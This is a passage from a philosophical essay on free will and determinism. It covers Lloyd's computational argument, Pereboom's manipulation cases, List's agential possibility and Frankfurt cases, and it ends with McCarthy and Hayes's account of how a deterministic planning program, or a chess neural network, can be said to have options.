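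The account also assumes that people can form these beliefs at will. Fernandes imagines Raamy, who is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim into a certain river, he would do it. But the river is full of crocodiles, and he is too frightened even to imagine swimming there. Believing that he would swim would make it true, yet he doesn't feel free to decide to swim. If we add that agents must seem to themselves able to form the belief, that apparent ability already explains the feeling of freedom, and Velleman's licence adds nothing to the explanation.

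These objections are convincing against the claim that deciders have a special right to ignore evidence. They are less convincing against a simpler point, which still holds if decisions are not beliefs. If Tamsin decided to stay up, she wouldn't be making a mistake about the evidence, because she wouldn't be trying to report what it shows. But this doesn't make it possible for her to stay up if the past and the laws of nature have fixed that she will go to bed.

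### Lloyd's two results

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) tries to explain the feeling of freedom by the limits of computation. He assumes that deciders are physical systems and that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can simulate the laws of physics. He allows the machine to use random guesses or quantum effects and considers only yes-or-no decisions.

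His first result adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose there were a perfect general predictor, a program that takes any decider and any problem and predicts whether the decider will answer "yes", answer "no" or never answer. We could then build a contrarian decider that takes the description of any decider and uses the predictor to find out what that decider would do with its own description as the problem. The contrarian answers "no" if the prediction is "yes", and "yes" if the prediction is "no" or "never". When the contrarian is given its own description, it therefore does something other than what the predictor predicts, so no such predictor can exist.

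This case is like the box with two lights, except that the contrarian runs the predictor as part of its own program. The proof shows that no single method can predict every decider, but not that any particular decision is unpredictable. As Lloyd says, some deciders can be predicted all the time.

The result also depends on having no time limit. If deciders have a fixed number of steps, T, and giving no answer by then counts as "no", as when a dog that hasn't decided to flee has to fight, anyone can find out what a decider will do by running its program for T steps. Lloyd therefore needs a separate argument about time. If a general method could always give its answer within T steps, a contrarian could use it and reverse the answer within the time limit, which is the same contradiction as before. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider. According to Lloyd, about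 T² steps are enough to work out the contrarian's reversed answers, which might mean around a million steps for a limit of 1,000.

In his summary, Lloyd goes further and claims that a decider can't know her decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process, which takes at least as much effort as deciding. But the result covers only what must sometimes happen, so it doesn't support a claim about every decision. If the robot wasted a million steps counting before it compared its two corridors, a predictor could skip the counting and finish sooner. Lloyd himself describes spending a long time over the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe and always ordering the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order, presumably without simulating his deliberation.

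"Longer" here also means more computational steps, not more seconds. A faster computer could take more steps than the decider and still finish first.

Lloyd ends with four questions that a person or machine can use to test itself: does it make decisions, could a computer in principle simulate its reasoning, can it at least partly simulate itself and others, and can it predict its own decisions? A subject that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system might pass. He leaves it to compatibilists and incompatibilists to dispute whether a subject that passes actually has free will.

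### Does it matter how long the prediction takes?

Ismael finds Lloyd's explanation peculiar. Even if Tamsin could quickly simulate her decision, she could look at the result and do the opposite. Ismael thinks this ability to prove wrong any prediction they are shown explains much better why people think they are free, and captures the sense in which they are. It is a plausible explanation of why people think they are free, but the box with two lights has the same ability, so an account of how people are free needs something more.

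*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) gives another reason to doubt that the speed of a prediction matters to free will. Krumm and Müller imagine John, a cook who knows thousands of breakfasts and sometimes makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. One night, scientists scan him and his apartment, put the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and start a simulation of his morning. The simulation might finish before breakfast or long afterwards, but either way it correctly shows him making the omelette, without any input from his actual thinking that morning. They argue that whether John has free will can't depend on whether the simulation finishes before he does.

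They think it matters more how the computer gets its answer. If it has to go through something that corresponds to John's thoughts of his wife, then those thoughts are in some sense the source of the omelette, even inside the safe. They conjecture that for most computations, a successful prediction has to contain a step-by-step copy of the process, however long it takes. They haven't proved this and are still looking for a precise way to state it. If the conjecture is true, it would support the idea that John's thinking is the source of his choice, but he would still make the omelette every time the same morning was run again.

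### Missing information in a determined world

Only Ismael's account of missing information comes close to saying that the future itself is open. She argues that determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the world could know enough to predict the future. In Newton's physics, someone who knows about any number of past events still can't rule out interference from something else unless they also know that there is nothing else.

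In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light. A choice that someone will make one second from now could be affected by events happening now up to about 300,000 kilometres away, and no signal from those events can have reached the person yet. Ismael adds that relativity gives no objective sense to the claim that such distant events have "already" happened. She concludes that nothing in a decision's causal past, the events that could have affected it, fixes the decision until the person makes it.

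Yet she accepts that in such a world the complete state across all of space still fixes the future. Objective possibility is judged against that complete state, so only one decision is objectively possible. The openness she describes also isn't special to decisions, since whether a kettle boils in the next second depends just as much on what might arrive from 300,000 kilometres away.

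## Does openness to the agent amount to the ability to do otherwise?

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he has longed to see. When he wakes, he doesn't know the door is locked, and he stays because he enjoys the company. Locke thought the man stays voluntarily but is not free to leave.

During the conversation, the man may wonder whether to go home. Going home is open to him in the defined sense, just as catching the last train was open to the clerk who didn't know it had gone. The man also meets Pereboom's openness and efficacy conditions, but he can't leave. Conversely, a prisoner who wrongly thinks the guard has locked his cell can walk out, although walking out isn't open to him.

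So an agent can lack the ability to do otherwise even if it doesn't know what it will do and thinks the matter is up to it. The ability depends on facts about agents and their surroundings, and philosophers disagree about which facts. An incompatibilist may say that in a deterministic world everybody is like Locke's man, with the past and the laws of nature as the lock. A compatibilist will answer that a lock would keep the man in even if he tried to leave, whereas determinism wouldn't. If the door were unlocked and he decided to go, he would get out, even in a deterministic world.

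### Deliberation without deserved blame

Pereboom thinks that people who believe in determinism can deliberate rationally, but he denies that anyone in a deterministic world has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame. Caruso explains that Pereboom means "basic" desert. A person deserves blame in this sense just because she did something she understood to be wrong, not because blaming her will have good effects.

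Pereboom doubts that indeterminism would give people the control that basic desert requires. He thinks a woman lacks this control if nothing about her settles which of two undetermined decisions she makes. She might have it if she herself, and not just events in her, caused the decision, but he finds this hard to reconcile with our best physical theories.

His two views are consistent. Someone's ability to deliberate rationally depends on what she believes while she makes up her mind, but whether she deserves blame depends, in his view, on what actually caused her act. He can say that a car thief rationally weighed stealing the car against leaving it, and also that the thief doesn't deserve blame, because causes beyond the thief's control determined the decision.

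To show that determinism excludes basic desert, Pereboom describes four cases in which a man called Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill another man, White. In the first case, neuroscientists intervene while Plum reasons. By the fourth, the cause is an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. Cohen modelled his series about Betty and the two buttons on these cases, and the causes change in the same way.

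In every case, Plum responds to reasons, has the general ability to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and doesn't act on an irresistible desire. Pereboom judges that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

A compatibilist can't dismiss Plum's first case by appealing to the efficacy condition, as a determinist can with Betty's, because Plum's selfish reasoning does produce his decision.

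Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He says it isn't clear at the outset that Plum lacks responsibility in the fourth case, so if the cases are alike, it isn't clear in the first one either. Pereboom replies that someone who is undecided about whether ordinary determined people are responsible should let the manipulation cases influence her. That seems right, but it leaves open how much weight she should give them. A reader who finds it obvious that ordinary people deserve blame still has a reason to doubt Pereboom's verdict on the first case.

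### What someone would do if she chose to

Many compatibilists think that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise. On the traditional account, a person can do something when she would succeed if she tried or chose to do it. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, cites G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer as examples of this approach. The account correctly implies that Locke's man cannot leave, since he would fail if he tried. It is also compatible with determinism. For example, a match that stays in its box would have lit if someone had struck it, even if the past had determined that nobody would strike it.

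In 1964 Roderick Chisholm objected that such a conditional can be true of someone who lacks the ability. Suppose a murderer would have refrained if he had chosen to, but could not have chosen to. Then it seems he could not have refrained.

Keith Lehrer later gave an example in which someone offers him a bowl of small, round, red candies. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, since nothing is wrong with his arm. But he can't bring himself to choose to, so he can't take one.

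List adapts another argument of Lehrer's, which concerns meaning. Consider two statements about a woman and some act:

- She doesn't try to do it.
- If she doesn't try to do it, she can't do it.

Together they imply that she can't do it, but they don't contradict the claim that she would succeed if she tried. So "she can do it" and "she would succeed if she tried" do not mean the same thing. The argument doesn't require the second statement to ever be true of anyone, because it depends only on what the statements imply.

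These objections don't rule out that the conditional is part of what ability requires. A compatibilist could add that the person must also be able to *choose* the act. But she then has to explain that ability too, and if she says it means that the person would choose the act if they chose to choose it, the same objection applies.

In her 1998 book *Freedom and Responsibility*, Hilary Bok uses the conditional differently. She distinguishes a theoretical standpoint, from which people explain and predict events, from a practical standpoint, from which they decide what to do. From the practical standpoint, people's alternatives are the acts they would perform if they chose them. They can't start by ruling out the acts they won't choose, because they have yet to decide which acts those are.

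So a determinist who is choosing between the bus and the walk home is right to consider both. But Bok's alternatives differ from options that are merely open to the agent. Locke's man, for example, wrongly thinks leaving is one of his alternatives.

Bok's account is less helpful about blame. A judge isn't deciding what the thief should do, and by the time of the trial the thief isn't either. Bok replies in effect that people can also look back from the practical standpoint, to work out how to act better. Caruso counts her view among those that treat responsibility as answerability, which roughly means being open to requests for one's reasons. Pereboom accepts that kind of responsibility because it doesn't involve basic desert. So the practical standpoint may support a useful form of responsibility without settling whether the thief deserves blame.

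### Abilities as dispositions

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Philosophers say the packing masks the glass's disposition to break. Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin use dispositions like this to improve on the conditional account. For Fara, roughly, a person can do something if she has the disposition to do it when she tries in suitable circumstances. Vihvelin treats free will as a bundle of dispositions, including those a person uses when she chooses for reasons.

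This view handles Lehrer's candy example better. The man in the example has a working arm, but he lacks the disposition to choose a candy when he has good reason to. Determinism doesn't remove a disposition that a person fails to use, just as it doesn't stop an unbroken glass from being fragile.

List's main objection concerns a pianist who can generally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes under the pressure of an audition. She still has the general disposition to play it well, but there is little she can do at that moment to play better. List agrees with Ann Whittle that such general abilities are not the freedom that moral responsibility requires.

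A dispositionalist can answer that the pianist also needs an occasion when nothing masks her ability. But if her stage fright counts as a mask, an incompatibilist will ask why the brain state that determines an ordinary choice doesn't count as one too. One good answer is that stage fright spoils the pianist's attempts, whereas the brain state of someone who decides to skip the audition doesn't spoil any attempt to go. This difference seems real, but it again depends on what would happen if the person tried, and the incompatibilist wanted to know whether she could have tried.

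### Allowing small changes

The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a short putt and being annoyed because he could have holed it. He insisted that he meant he could have holed it in the conditions exactly as they were. If we hold every detail of the situation fixed and determinism is true, Austin misses every time. In *Who's Afraid of Determinism?* (2002), Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett say this narrow method is the wrong way to find out what he could have done, and they prefer a broad one that also considers slightly different situations. On their view, if Austin holes the putt in many of these, he could have holed it.

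The broad method describes well how people test an ability. A golfer who wants to know whether she can hole short putts takes twenty of them, and no two are exactly alike. But the method needs a rule about which circumstances may change. Locke's man could have left the room if the bolt on the door had been three centimetres further back, but that tiny change doesn't show that he was able to leave while the door was bolted.

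List finds the method somewhat ad hoc for a similar reason. He proposes a rule instead, which is to hold fixed everything that our best theory of human agency describes, including a person's beliefs, goals and large-scale surroundings, and let the finer physical details vary. The bolt is part of those surroundings, so it stays where it is. Whatever is possible given what we hold fixed is agentially possible.

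### Four exact states

Suppose a woman finds a wallet full of cash. At noon, her body and everything around it may be in any of four exact physical states. The laws are deterministic, so each state leads to only one action.

| Exact state at noon | Agent-level state | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M: she wants the money and believes she should hand the wallet in | A: keeps the wallet |
| 2 | M | B: hands the wallet in |
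| 3 | N: she has a compulsion to keep whatever she finds | A: keeps the wallet |
| 4 | N | A: keeps the wallet |

States 1 and 2 differ in some detail, perhaps the timing of a few nerve impulses, that doesn't appear in a description of what she believes and wants. Both therefore realise M. If we hold only M fixed, she may keep the wallet or hand it in, so both actions are agentially possible. In N she can only keep it. The conditional account has trouble with N, because she might well hand the wallet in if she chose to. List's account gives the more natural answer that she can't.

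List states this with histories. A history h assigns an exact state, h(t), to every time t. Determinism says that if two histories are the same up to some time, they are the same for ever. Let σ(s) be the agent-level state that the exact state s realises, so that σ(1) = σ(2) = M and σ(3) = σ(4) = N. There are then two kinds of possibility at a time t in a history h:

- An action is physically possible if the agent performs it in some lawful history that matches h exactly up to t.
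- An action is agentially possible if the agent performs it in some lawful history h′ where σ(h′(u)) = σ(h(u)) for every time u up to t. In other words, h′ matches h at the agent level up to t.

Under determinism, the only history that matches h exactly is h itself. But two histories, one passing through state 1 and the other through state 2, can match at the agent level if the woman has had the same beliefs, goals and surroundings in both. Their exact pasts must differ, because under determinism the same exact past would lead to the same future.

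The model shows that this is consistent, but not that agential possibility matters. To argue that it matters, List relies on the principle that our best scientific theories are our guide to what is real. Physicists accept that electrons exist, for example, because electrons are indispensable to their theories. He thinks the best theories of human behaviour are versions of decision theory, which assigns every agent a set of possible actions. Adding or removing an action that the agent doesn't choose can change what the theory predicts, which would be odd if she could never have chosen it.

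He accepts that science could prove him wrong. If psychologists found that beliefs, goals and surroundings always fix a single action, M would be like N, and people would lack free will in his sense. He thinks this unlikely, since research on genes, upbringing and social background has explained only part of the variation in behaviour.

Agential possibility may also be too weak a condition for ability. If the woman buys a lottery ticket, it is agentially possible that she picks the winning numbers, but she isn't able to pick them at will. List mentions David Storrs-Fox's suggestion that ability should also require that she would succeed if she tried. This addition seems necessary, for the same reason as in the case of the miners and their rescuers.

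### Could she have got from state 1 to B?

Suppose the woman is in state 1 and keeps the wallet. Nothing she could have done at noon would have put her in state 2, because that would have required a different exact past. M leaves both actions possible only because it describes her incompletely. In a comment on List's blog post *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, Jesús Zamora compares this to the weather. Temperatures and wind speeds for every square metre of the earth's surface may not settle whether it will rain somewhere tomorrow, but this doesn't show that the atmosphere has several real futures.

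In the post itself, List discusses the charge that agent-level openness is only ignorance, and gives three replies:

- Scientists rightly accept what each level of description needs for its explanations, and don't treat only the lowest level as real.
- To say that state 1 fixes the action is just to repeat that the world is deterministic at the physical level. Indeterminism at the agent level means that M doesn't fix the action, and it doesn't.
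- There may be no lowest level. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is coherent. In such a world, nobody could ask whether the world as a whole was deterministic.

He is right that agential possibility isn't ignorance, since someone who knew that the woman was in state 1 would still agree that M is compatible with handing the wallet in. But that compatibility is a fact about M, and the objection concerns what she could do on this occasion. The third reply doesn't answer the objection either, because the objector needs only some level at which a state she doesn't control fixes her action, whether or not there are lower levels.

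In *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019), List argues that van Inwagen's argument from the past and the laws makes a category mistake by mixing physical claims with claims about what agents can do. But List's own account connects the two levels, since it says that exact physical states determine agent-level states. If it makes sense to say that state 1 realises M, it also makes sense to ask whether anyone in state 1 can do B.

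Wright, in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, argues that ordinary people connect the levels too. His example is someone in London who wonders on Friday whether to visit a friend in Manchester the next day, and then stays at home. If determinism is true, the atoms of her body could not have been anywhere but London on Saturday. Her body therefore could not have been elsewhere either, and she can't go anywhere without it.

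List would reject the step from what her atoms could do to what her body could do. Wright supports that step with the example of a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surface around the slit. The scientists can't tell the firings apart beforehand, so at their level of description either light might come on. Suppose an atom passes through. Wright says that once we know this atom could not have hit the surface, it seems wrong to insist that the green light could have come on.

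Most people would probably agree with him about the light. But Kratzer's account of "can" explains their reaction in a way List could accept, because learning about the atom adds to the facts we have in mind. It remains open which facts we should consider when we ask whether someone deserves blame.

Wright's other objection addresses that question and seems stronger. Decision theorists use choices to *explain* behaviour, but people who ask about free will often want to know whether blame is *justified*. Anthropologists can explain a religious ritual by citing what the worshippers believe about their gods, without showing that the gods exist or that the ritual makes sense. Likewise, a theory that needs agential possibilities to predict what people do may not show whether those possibilities are enough for responsibility.

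List replied to Wright in correspondence that responsibility belongs to the agent level, so we should test claims about it there. But Wright had already agreed that we talk about responsibility in terms of agents. He was asking whether responsibility also has a condition that physical determinism would violate. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says that responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. This doesn't answer Wright, because the woman with the wallet may have that capacity whether or not determinism is true.

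Other critics dispute whether the model reconciles determinism with real alternatives. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the foundations of the problem of free will*, accept that it is formally consistent but deny that it establishes a satisfactory form of compatibilism. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a simple probabilistic model to show that, on List's own assumptions, physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agent level.

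Sekatskaya and Gebharter's *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (2024) seems to give the fairest diagnosis of List's view. Incompatibilists hold that only situations with the same past and laws as the actual one show what a person can do. List appears to accept this because he holds the woman's agent-level past fixed, but he lets her exact past vary, since otherwise she could not have been in state 2. Earlier compatibilists also consider situations in which the past was slightly different, so Sekatskaya and Gebharter conclude that List's view is a version of this earlier compatibilism. They don't regard this as a defeat for List, and think his view can avoid Gebharter's earlier argument if he accepts their conclusion.

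However, according to *No easy compatibilism*, many philosophers find it unacceptable to deny that the past and the laws are fixed. List's rule about what may vary is more principled than Taylor and Dennett's, but someone who insists on holding the exact past fixed has no more reason to accept his rule than theirs.

### Responsibility without alternatives

Some compatibilists avoid this dispute by denying that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued for this view in 1969. In a typical version of his example, Black wants Jones to kill someone and has secretly arranged to control Jones's brain if Jones shows any sign of deciding not to. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the killing, but he seems fully to blame for it.

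Jones is in a similar position to Locke's man. He knows nothing about Black, so refraining is open to him in the defined sense, even though he can't refrain. Frankfurt argues that this inability doesn't excuse Jones, because it played no part in why he killed.

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet replied with a dilemma about the sign that Black watches for. If the sign, or whatever causes it, determines what Jones will decide, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist won't agree that Jones is to blame. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise after giving the sign.

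Pereboom designed a case to escape both halves of the dilemma. Joe is thinking about claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only if he first paid a certain amount of attention to them. He can pay that attention whenever he likes, but he might still decide to cheat. A neuroscientist has secretly put a device in his brain that would make him decide to cheat if it detected this attention. Joe never pays enough attention, so the device stays idle, and he cheats.

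Joe's inattention never determines that he will cheat, because he could always start paying attention a moment later. But he can't avoid deciding to cheat. His one alternative is to pay attention and set off the device, and he would then be blameless because the device would have caused his decision. Pereboom thinks this alternative can't explain why Joe is to blame for the decision he actually makes, because Joe has no idea that paying attention would make him blameless.

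The alternative may still be relevant. Joe could and should have thought harder about whether cheating was wrong. Someone who thinks that blame requires alternatives can blame him for not doing so and treat his decision to cheat as a result of that failure. The case makes it plausible that Joe is responsible for a decision he couldn't have avoided, but not that he would be responsible if he had never had any alternatives.

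Dennett's example in *Elbow Room* (1984), which needs no hidden device, is Luther's statement that he could do no other. Dennett argued that Luther was taking full responsibility for his stand, not making an excuse. List holds that Luther could have given in, but only by betraying his convictions. Kane allows that Luther's character may have determined his act, but thinks Luther was responsible for it because earlier, undetermined choices had helped form that character.

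Whichever reading is right, Luther's case shows that some kinds of "I can't" don't reduce responsibility, because the inability comes from the person's own view of what he has most reason to do. A compulsive thief's inability is different, because she would go on stealing even if she saw excellent reasons to stop. This difference holds whether or not determinism is true, but it doesn't show that determinism is compatible with responsibility. Pereboom accepts that people can be to blame for an act even when they had no alternative, but he remains an incompatibilist because he thinks a person must be the source of her act in a way that determinism rules out.

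### What blame would have to require

The two sides can agree that the exact past led to state 1, that the woman who kept the wallet acted without compulsion, that she would have handed it in if she had chosen to, and that M was compatible with her doing so. They can still disagree about whether her deserving blame requires that handing it in was possible given the exact past and the laws of nature. Pereboom wouldn't explain why she deserves blame by that possibility, but he too thinks she doesn't deserve it if the past and the laws determined her act.

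Compatibilists can point out that people accept locked doors, compulsions and ignorance as excuses, and that each of these affects what a person would do if she saw good reason to act differently. Determinism has no such effect, and if it were an excuse, it would excuse everybody for everything. This pattern of excuses is good evidence about how people use blame, but it doesn't prove that the blame is fair. Plum's first case suggests that people might accept a further excuse if they knew more about what had caused an action.

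Incompatibilists can compare the woman with another woman in state 2. Both are in M, so they have the same beliefs, goals and temptation, yet one keeps the wallet and the other hands it in because of a physical detail that neither chose or could have noticed. Alfred Mele raises this problem for List, since it isn't up to the agent which exact state realises M. List replies that only some of the actions possible for a person are rational given her beliefs and preferences, so an action can be hers for good reasons even though she could have done something else. But as Mele says, the physical detail also settles whether she takes the rational option.

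The same problem arises if the women's choices are undetermined. Two women could then have exactly the same past, and one would keep the wallet while the other handed it in. Possibility given the exact past and laws may be necessary for deserved blame, but it doesn't by itself explain why one woman deserves blame and the other doesn't. This counts against the idea that such possibility is what the first woman is missing, but it doesn't support the idea that she deserves blame without it.

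Pereboom would treat her the same way whatever the answer. Someone can ask her why she kept the wallet and whether she thinks it was right, so that she recognises a tendency to act badly and tries to change it. The aim is to protect other people, repair her relations with them and improve what she does later. For this to work, she has to respond to reasons, and handing in the next wallet she finds has to be open to her.

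## How can a deterministic program have options?

Anyone who writes a planning program must give "can" a definite meaning. The program must work out which actions it can take and compare them, although its code and data already determine which one it will take. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the problem of free will took an "acute but concrete form" in such programs. They wanted a sense of "can" that would let a program show that it has alternatives without denying that it is a deterministic machine.

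### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes describe the world as a set of connected parts. Each part has a state and sends signals that depend on it. At each tick of a clock, a fixed rule determines each part's next state from its present state and the signals it receives. The starting states therefore determine everything that follows.

To find out what one part of a deterministic system can do, we disconnect its outputs from the rest of the system and treat the lines they fed as inputs that anyone may set. The part can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually produce it while the rest of the system keeps running by its own rules.

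Their example has three parts, whose states are whole numbers and all start at 0:

- Part 1 adds 1 to its state at each tick. It sends part 2 the signal 2 when its own state is 0, and the signal 1 otherwise.
- Part 2 adds to its state the signal from part 1 and twice the signal from part 3.
- Part 3 stays at 0 if it is at 0. It sends part 2 the signal 0 when its state is 0, and the signal 1 otherwise.

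| Time | State of part 1 | Signal from part 1 | Signal from part 3 | State of part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Part 2 skips state 1 and never returns to it, because its state never falls. If we cut the line from part 1 and send the signal 1 along it at time 0, part 2 goes to 0 + 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, so part 1 can put part 2 in state 1. If we cut the line from part 3 instead, part 1 is still connected and sends 2 at time 0. Part 2 then goes to 2 or higher whatever arrives on part 3's line, so part 3 can't put it in state 1.

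In a later revision of this account, McCarthy (2000) says that part 1 can put part 2 in state 1 "but won't". Similarly, the delivery robot can take corridor B but won't. It can because, if we cut the line between its program and its motors and send the signal for B, the robot goes down B. If a fire door has shut B, the robot can't take it, because no sequence of motor signals gets the robot through.

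McCarthy and Hayes claim that, for a program that decides by reasoning, "can achieve" should mean roughly "would achieve with some sequence of outputs". The program hasn't yet computed what it will do, so it should consider everything it can achieve in this sense.

The definition needs more detail when signals also arrive from outside the system. Suppose somebody is going to open one of two doors, and the robot has to get through. No single list of motor signals works for both doors, so under one version of the definition the robot can't get through. But a program that used the camera to find the open door would succeed either way, so under a second version the robot can. McCarthy and Hayes didn't know which version was better, and McCarthy later expected both to be useful.

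On either version, what a part can do depends on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. McCarthy thinks this matches an ordinary complaint about lack of freedom. He says East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics.

### Where to make the cut

The answer changes with the place of the cut. McCarthy and Hayes show this with a person:

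| Place of the cut | What he can do | What he cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| At the joints | Jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over | Fit through a hole that is too small |
| Where nerve signals reach the muscles | Ride a unicycle, since the right nerve signals would keep him upright | Jump over a building |
| After an imagined "organ of will", which sends decisions to the rest of the brain | Dial a particular number | Dial the President's secret number, which he doesn't know |

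The telephone case doesn't quite follow from the definition. An organ of will could send the decisions "dial 2", "dial 0" and so on, and some sequence of these would reach the President. To conclude that the man can't call the President, McCarthy and Hayes have to count only a decision to do that very thing, "dial the President's number", which the rest of his brain can't carry out. The case of the miners and their rescuers required the same restriction.

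None of these cuts explains why someone might say, "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings." We could keep narrowing the meaning of "can" until a person can do only what he actually does, but then the word would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best sense. In *Free will and determinism*, a letter to a colleague, McCarthy (1984) admitted that their paper had not made this clear enough and was open to "carping". Where we make the cut determines which facts we hold fixed, as Kratzer's phrase "in view of" does.

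### Is the division into parts arbitrary?

Cutting a line requires first dividing the world into parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people. The other treats all the heads as one part and all the bodies as another, and may therefore get different answers about who can do what. The first Martian can reply that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that when the meeting ends, the heads will stop interacting with each other but keep interacting with their bodies.

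A counting argument supports this reply. If we write each of a system's *k* possible states in its own cell of a grid, we can describe the system as two parts, one whose state is the row and one whose state is the column. We can fill in the grid in an enormous number of ways, but only a few systems have a division in which the two parts affect each other through a small number of different signals. McCarthy and Hayes infer that a system with one such division is very unlikely to have another that is really different. They conclude that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has an objective and preferred status.

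A system that has one neat division may well have others, which weakens the inference. For example, three loosely connected parts can form two groups in three ways, and a person can be neatly divided from the world at the joints or at the nerves. So the argument works against the Martian who lumps the heads together, but it doesn't show which of the cuts in the table to choose.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that whether something is an agent depends on several arbitrary choices, starting with where we draw its boundary. If a learning program uses a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network or only around its last few layers, and this choice can change important facts about the program, such as which policy is best for it.

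Calling the choice of cut "arbitrary" seems too strong for the robot. An engineer who wants to know what new software could achieve has a good reason to cut the line between the program and the motors, since the program is the part she can replace. Once she has chosen the cut, the answer doesn't depend on her opinions.

### Greedy John

The 1969 definition leaves out how a part selects its signals. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes the simplest kind of selection that he thinks deserves the name of free will. He uses a logical language in which Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows if someone performs action a in situation s. A theory made up of such statements branches, because it gives a result for each action and doesn't say which action occurs. For a choice between two actions, McCarthy adds two formulas, given here in slightly simplified notation:

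1. Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)
2. Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

The first formula means that in s the actor does whatever he chooses. The second means that he chooses a1 if he prefers its result, and a2 otherwise.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers a situation in which he is richer. In situation S0, action A1 would leave him with $2 million and A2 would leave him with $1 million. We can't predict what he will do from these results alone, but he prefers the result of A1, so formula 2 gives A1 as his choice, and formula 1 then implies that he does it. The complete theory is deterministic, yet it contains a branching theory, because formula 2 determines John's choice by comparing the results of the different actions.

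It may seem odd to speak of the result of A2 if the world will never contain it. McCarthy answers that the agent doesn't compute complete states of the world, only rough descriptions of them. The 1969 paper has a good example in Mr Smith, who could sell his car to somebody for $250 but isn't going to. Nothing settles what mood he would be in after the sale, or how quickly he would get back to his office. But he knows enough about that situation to turn the offer down. So an agent can compare actions without working out how the past would have had to differ for it to take each one. (A program that tries to prove theorems about its own action faces further difficulties.)

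McCarthy calls this free will "simple" because it leaves out praise and blame and doesn't require the agent to know that it has choices. Greedy John needs only two actions, their expected results and a preference.

### Lookup tables and look-ahead

McCarthy's criterion concerns how a system arrives at its action. A typical program for noughts and crosses considers its possible moves. But the game has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each one in a table, and a program that looked up its moves there would play in exactly the same way. According to McCarthy, only the program that considers its possible moves has simple free will. Ken Thompson built chess programs that also look up their moves when five or fewer pieces remain.

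Behaviour can still be evidence of what happens inside. In an experiment McCarthy proposed, an ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles and ends up with either that ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the bounces. That would be good evidence, though an ape that had found a shortcut might also pass.

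McCarthy conjectured that successful chess programs need at least simple free will, because a table for the full game would be far too large. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) present a difficult case for this conjecture. They trained neural networks on about 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead. Their largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people, without any explicit search. It doesn't work like a table of stored positions, because almost every new game includes many positions that weren't in its training data.

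This network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. So the program compares actions without explicitly working out the position each one leads to. McCarthy considered a more general version of his theory, in which the agent has preferences between actions themselves. He doubted it was useful, because he couldn't see where such preferences would come from except preferences between results. This program's preferences between moves come from Stockfish's searches, which took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing.

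Ruoss and colleagues also describe two other designs. One works out the position after every legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent in the worst one, which fits McCarthy's original formulas. The other predicts Stockfish's move from the present position, which is closer to a table. All three designs could choose the same move.

Even the last kind of design doesn't determine what a network learns to do internally. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined the network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without its usual search program. The network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. Cruz found information inside it about moves up to seven ahead, though only weak signs of the seventh. In puzzles with two promising lines of play, interfering with the network's processing of squares that mattered to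 one line often made it switch to the other. This suggests it considers several continuations, although nobody programmed it to search for them.

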